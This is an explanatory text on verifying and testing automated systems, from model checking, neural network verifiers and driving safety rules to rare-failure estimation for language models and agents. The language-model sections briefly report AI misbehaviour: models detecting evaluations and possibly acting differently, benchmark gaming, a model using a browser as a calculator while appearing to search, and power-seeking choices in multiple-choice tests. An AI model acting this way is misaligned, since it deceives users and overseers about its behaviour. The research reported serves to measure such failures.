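Model checking applies to systems that change over time. A model checker starts from the system's initial states, follows every possible step and records each new state. If it reaches a forbidden state, it reports the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states first, no forbidden state is reachable.

For the traffic-light controller, a model checker could prove that the highway and the farm road never have green lights at the same time. It would need to examine only the 32 combinations of state and input, but the proof would cover input sequences of any length.

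The number of states is again the obstacle. Twenty such controllers along a road have 4^20 combined states, or about 1.1 trillion, and 40 have about 10^24. Engineers call this growth "state explosion."

One remedy is to represent states symbolically. If a system has 100 on-off lights, the condition "the first light is on" describes half of its 2^100 states without listing any. Symbolic model checkers store such conditions in decision diagrams, like the ones programs use to count routes, and calculate the next steps for whole sets of states at once. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method on systems with about 10^20 states. The diagrams stay small only if the system is regular enough.

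Abstraction merges states whose differences shouldn't matter. For an emergency brake that operates below 20 metres, a model might replace the exact distance with "below 20 metres" or "20 metres or more". The simplified model has to allow everything the original can do, and it usually allows more. If the simplified model cannot reach a collision, the original can't either. If it can, the collision may exist only because the simplification removed some detail, so the tool adds detail and checks again.

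Both remedies need a model, and driving software is hard to model faithfully. *An Efficient Method for Testing Autonomous Driving Software against Nondeterministic Influences* (Minnerup, 2017) therefore runs the real planning and control software in a simulator. The test program saves the state of the entire software system, tries one set of sensor errors and road-user movements, then returns to the saved state and tries another. It skips states that resemble ones it has already explored, and divides the state space more finely as the search continues. This finds faults faster than random simulation, but it isn't a proof, because the software may behave differently in two states that the program treats as alike.

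### Verifying the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot show that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

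Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs between its inputs and its scores. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

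Each ReLU in a network either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs do which, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

A network with two ReLUs shows how a verifier can avoid most of the combinations. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the verifier must prove that it never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives a number from 0 to 1, so adding their maximums shows only that the output is at most 2. If the verifier splits the problem at zero, the second ReLU gives 0 for every positive x and the first gives 0 for every negative x. The output is then at most 1 in both halves, which proves the limit for infinitely many inputs.

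Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It searches for an input that violates the property, and at first allows some ReLUs to have inconsistent inputs and outputs. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to resolve the inconsistency. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the behaviour of all the others.

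One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. This must hold for any direction and heading. The first row below gives the results for this property.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
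|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: low score for "clear of conflict" | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
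| Large vertical separation after a weak left advisory: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue to recommend turning after a turn advisory. The researchers discovered that the property was too strict only when they tried to prove it.

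### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams had entered by July 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It calculates bounds for each layer on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, much as in the two-ReLU example.

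Checking the ACAS Xu properties has become routine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results for networks of different sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | No answer |
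|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label if pixel values change by up to 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 | 29 | 71 |
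| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a case is to settle. The tool settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the cases for transformers with fewer than 80,000. The size of the input region and the kinds of operations in the network also matter. These results don't measure how often a property is provable in general, because the organisers of some benchmarks had removed the easiest cases.

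A single proof can cover an enormous number of images. The transformers take pictures with 3,072 pixel values. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are up to 3^3072 possible pictures, or about 10^1,465, which is far more than the number of legal Go positions, but they all look practically identical to a person. In another benchmark, the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by at most 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such small changes doesn't cover the same scene in rain or from a metre to the left.

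An unchanged label can also be wrong. Both transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The traffic-sign networks are more accurate, at 82% to 96% on their main test sets, but the tool found a misleading alteration in 43 of 45 cases.

Verification tools can also have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. A tester can reduce this risk by running several tools, and researchers are developing verifiers that produce proofs a separate program can check.

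Rounding makes some answers depend on the computer. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but a computer running the network rounds them at every step. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They tightened the rules for 2026 to require a counterexample's input to meet the stated constraints exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle cases very close to the limit, because their reference computer rounds too.

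### A provable following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies proof to driving decisions. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking considered possible. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds, and then brakes at b, the least braking it guarantees.

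The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car, a shrinking gap is smallest when both have stopped. So a rear car that starts at least d metres behind the front car and responds as required never hits it.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum safe distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79.1 metres. If the rear car's minimum braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 39.1 metres. The proof is valid for both values and doesn't show which one is right for a particular road. If a developer assumes 6 m/s² and the car meets a wet surface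 that allows only 4, it will follow 40 metres too closely.

The rule also assumes that the car perceives the situation correctly. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and the car measures its speed as 30 m/s, the true minimum distance is 96.3 metres and the car will be 17 metres too close. The RSS proposal treats perception errors statistically and combines sensor systems whose errors are roughly independent. Showing that the errors are independent is difficult for the same reason it is with separately written programs.

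Other road users have to stay within the assumed limits as well. A truck that hits a bridge support decelerates at much more than 8 m/s², and a driver behind the automated car may not keep a safe distance. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. The developer also has to assume a maximum speed at which people hidden behind parked vehicles might step out.

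One of its rules about expectations is that other drivers give right of way, so a car should not take it by force. In 2016, a Google self-driving car hit a bus. Minnerup notes that the car's sensors had detected the bus and that it could have braked in time. Google explained that the car had predicted the bus would let it in.

### Where proof stops for a learned driving system

To prove that a car always brakes for pedestrians, an engineer would first have to define mathematically which camera images show a pedestrian, and nobody has such a definition. People can label millions of example images, but checking a network on those images is still testing, because it doesn't prove how the network will handle other images.

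One workaround is to use a second neural network, a generator, to define the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator turns five numbers, one of which is the distance to a vehicle, into a picture of that vehicle. A verifier then tries to prove that the network being checked estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a small range of those numbers. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved nine of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to fog if it never produces a vehicle in fog.

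The model of the world can be wrong too. A proof about braking may assume dry asphalt, correctly inflated tyres and a fixed brake delay, and engineers have to take measurements to find out whether these assumptions hold. Proofs are therefore as vulnerable as simulated tests to differences between the model and real roads. These differences can be easier to find with a proof, because its assumptions are written down and a tester can check each one.

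Even a correct proof about a correct model may concern a property much narrower than safety. A car can satisfy the following-distance rule and still run a red light, and a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the rule too. Engineers can add more properties, but somebody has to think of each one, as with the scenario categories.

### A small monitor around a large planner

A small program, called a monitor, can check each movement the planner proposes and replace dangerous ones with a simple fallback, such as braking in the lane. Engineers may then need to prove only that the monitor and the fallback are correct, without verifying the part of the system that learned to drive.

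A situation is recoverable if braking from that moment would avoid a collision under the stated assumptions. The monitor permits a movement only if the next situation will also be recoverable. Otherwise the car brakes, which is certain to avoid a collision if the present situation is recoverable. If the car starts in a recoverable situation, engineers can repeat this argument for each step to prove that it never collides, whatever the planner proposes. This holds even if the planner has billions of parameters or chooses its movements at random.

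Proof can still be useful in systems that contain large networks, but it requires an accurate description of the situations from which the system can recover. Researchers sometimes train a small network to identify these situations, then verify it for every state in a bounded range. VNN-COMP's 2025 benchmark of such networks covered control tasks with two to six state variables. Of its 12 cases, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved six networks correct and found errors in the other six. Traffic with ten vehicles has far more than six variables, so engineers usually rely on simpler, more cautious rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

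The monitor cannot correct perception errors. If the car doesn't detect a white truck, even a perfectly verified monitor will approve driving into it. Giving the monitor a separate radar or lidar can help, but how often that sensor and the main perception system miss the same object must still be estimated statistically from road data.

The fallback can also create danger. A car that stops on a motorway may avoid hitting the vehicles ahead but be hit from behind. A cautious monitor may brake so often that the service becomes unusable, but loosening its limits weakens the assumptions behind the proof. Engineers therefore still have to test how often the monitor intervenes, whether it needs to, and whether the perception system gives it the right information.

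## Testing language models and software agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Text, unlike traffic, therefore has a natural unit to count. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 strings of 100 tokens, roughly the length of a paragraph. There are more strings of 35 tokens than legal positions in Go.

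### How many prompts make sense

Most of these strings are absurd, as are most routes across a street grid. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew English tokens at random according to how often each occurs, and one result contains the words "one to shooting everyone Cor George around". A fairer count includes only tokens that could sensibly come next. Nobody has an exact figure for how many there are, so the table shows the count under several assumptions.

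| Sensible choices for each token | Strings of 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole vocabulary) | 10^500 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^130 |
| 10 | 10^100 |
| 3 | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Even with two choices per token, a billion tests per second would take 40 trillion years.

A model's answer to one phrasing of a question is weak evidence of how it will answer another, even if a person would consider them the same question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

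The same prompt can also produce different answers, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

### Counting an agent's tool calls

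A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, run a command or open a web page. Suppose an agent has ten tools and 20 sensible ways to use each. It then has 200 choices per call, so 50 calls allow 200^50 sequences, or about 10^115. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical run can involve hundreds of calls. Even with only two sensible choices per call, 300 calls allow about 2 × 10^90 sequences.

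Many of these sequences are equivalent. An agent can read ten files in 3,628,800 orders and learn the same things from each. But merging equivalent sequences doesn't make the list complete, because the result of each call depends on the agent's environment.

A tester can copy the files on one computer and restore them before each run. Websites are harder to restore because their owners can change them at any time. A command to install the latest version of a program may also have a different result next week. Other agents respond to what the tested agent does, so a complete list of test cases would have to include their choices too. The tested agent can also add to the list by writing a new program and running it.

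Williams and colleagues at OpenAI write that testers may be unable to reconstruct everything outside the conversation, but that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. Another model compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

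This shows that the simulated runs look realistic, but a plausible simulated response may still differ from what the real system would have returned. The sample also included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete code.

### What a benchmark score covers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, it would probably solve between 88% and 92% of that collection. The score can't be used to calculate such a range for other kinds of tasks. T-way coverage helps little with free text, because nobody can write a short list of the parameters that matter.

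Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary use in ways a model can detect. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves with users.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, summarises an agent's abilities as a time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

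In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured how long people take for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The last column below gives the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate if it passed every task in the group, assuming the tasks are independent random samples.

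| Tasks | Number | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | 228 | 1.3% |
| Eight hours or longer | 31 | 9.2% |
| Eight hours or longer, with measured human times | 5 | 45% |

Running each task several times doesn't solve this. METR runs each one six times, but 186 runs of the long tasks cover only 31 tasks. Tasks of similar length are not interchangeable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

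METR's time horizon estimates are imprecise because they rely on so few long tasks. In January, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval was wider with the older suite, from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The estimates also depend on which tasks are chosen. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% with the new suite, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had also affected its measurements.

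METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". When an agent completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

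A benchmark can also be easier to game when its result depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most for METR's estimates in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to influence the result.

An agent with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks of a given length, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row on different tasks of that length. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faulty instructions, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

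### Forecasting failures from a small test

If a model answers 10,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the same rule as for failure-free miles. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 30 failures in a billion would take 100 million test queries without a failure, and evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands.

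*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers then estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

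1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and calculate the share S of queries that score at least as high as each one.
3. They fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches the Gumbel distribution, so the line becomes straight far enough into the tail.

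For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is about one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
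| 100 | 0.0001% | Evaluation |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Evaluation |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Low probabilities also add up across queries. The chance of at least one bad answer in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of a bad answer to query i. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

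### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. For comparison, they also tested a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the tail. They mostly measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers.

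The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors. The last two rows are for evaluations of 1,000 queries.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20 times | 320 times |

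A typical error of a factor of 50 is large, although the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. The tail method's forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Its forecast was too low, which gives the developer false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated many answers to each query and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

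They also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. In the more useful cases, where no instructions in the evaluation had raised the probability of a misaligned choice above 50%, their method's average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

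The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. But users may change how they use a model once they learn what it can do, and people trying to misuse it may adapt to its refusals. The ten highest scores also have to lie far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. If one query in a million is of a kind that the evaluation never included, the scores don't reflect it, just as tests in a simulator without mattresses can't reveal crashes into them.

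The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but could not check this because generating enough queries would have been too expensive.

### Estimating rare outputs without seeing them

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem in which they could check the answers. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often random input would make a given token the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary random sampling to be useful.

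Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which samples more often from inputs that make the target token more likely. One chooses each input token independently. The other changes an input step by step, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

The other two methods extrapolate from numbers inside the model. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final internal activations and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent. The simplest method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

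Wu and Hilton measured errors with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. By this measure, both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, and the normal distribution method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The independent version of importance sampling worked best on the smaller models, and the step-by-step version on the larger ones.

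Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that don't depend on finding a failure.

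Wu and Hilton's experiments differed greatly from ordinary use. The tokens in each input were independent, and the behaviour being tested was the output of a single token, which a developer could block. They also adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have.

### Newer methods and real conversations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed the need for that adjustment with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. It also introduced a method, similar to subset simulation, that works on the model's internal activations. This method often did better than quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too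 high. These experiments still used models with one to four layers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models, using a copy of each model altered to give harmful answers more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

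For questions with clear answers, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates sampling on the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 questions. For a model that fails once in 10,000, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million questions to produce the 10,000 failures required for the same precision.

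*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long outputs from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method uses only a model's answers and produced estimates with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution of token combinations, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

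Williams and colleagues instead took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

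Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most large errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rate changed by at least half.

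The method also needs enough conversations to include the failure. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### What vehicles have and general-purpose models lack

A general-purpose language model often has no equivalent of a car's operational design domain (ODD) or of the human crash rate.

| For the tester | Automated vehicle | General-purpose model |
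|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | The ODD | Almost any text, with whatever tools someone connects |
| Task | Reach a destination safely | Whatever the user asks |
| Unit of use | A mile | A query, which may ask for a joke or a week's programming |
| Human comparison | Crashes per million miles | No general human error rate per query |
| Evidence of failure | Collisions usually leave damage | A wrong answer may go unnoticed |

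A narrower product can have most of these. If a company uses a model only to sort insurance letters into ten categories, it can test the model on a random sample of its letters and compare the model's errors with those of its staff. METR's data on how long people take to complete software tasks also allow a comparison with people, though these times measure a task's difficulty and not the harm from failing it.

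The most popular language models can receive more queries in a day than Waymo's fleet has driven miles in its history. This volume lets developers measure common failures soon after release, but only after users have experienced them.

### Tested uses or generalisation

Applying the rule for vehicles to language models would mean restricting each model to uses its developer has tested. The strongest argument for this is that how well a model performs in one area is a poor guide to how well it performs in another. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at areas beyond software, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents also do worse on messy tasks than on the self-contained ones that are easiest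 to score.

Restricting the subject of a conversation still leaves far too many prompts to test. Even if a model answers only tax questions, users can word them in countless ways, and some wordings may cause failures that others don't. Restricting an agent's tools gives a firmer guarantee. If the operating system prevents an agent from deleting files, no prompt can make it delete them, as long as the restriction works. The agent could still give bad advice or misuse the tools it has.

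Williams and colleagues instead use past conversations to predict future ones, and their results give this approach some support. If the surrounding system had been simulated perfectly, changes in what users asked would have made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data.

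This evidence concerns fairly common behaviour in ordinary chat. The main comparison left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues caution that the evidence does not show that forecasts would stay accurate if a model gained substantially new abilities to act, since old conversations may never involve those abilities. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to targeted tests.

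Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and use them to forecast how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. A developer could then expand access in stages, updating the forecast with real queries each time. This would reduce reliance on the original test set, but a new kind of query could still cause a failure before any such query appeared in the data.
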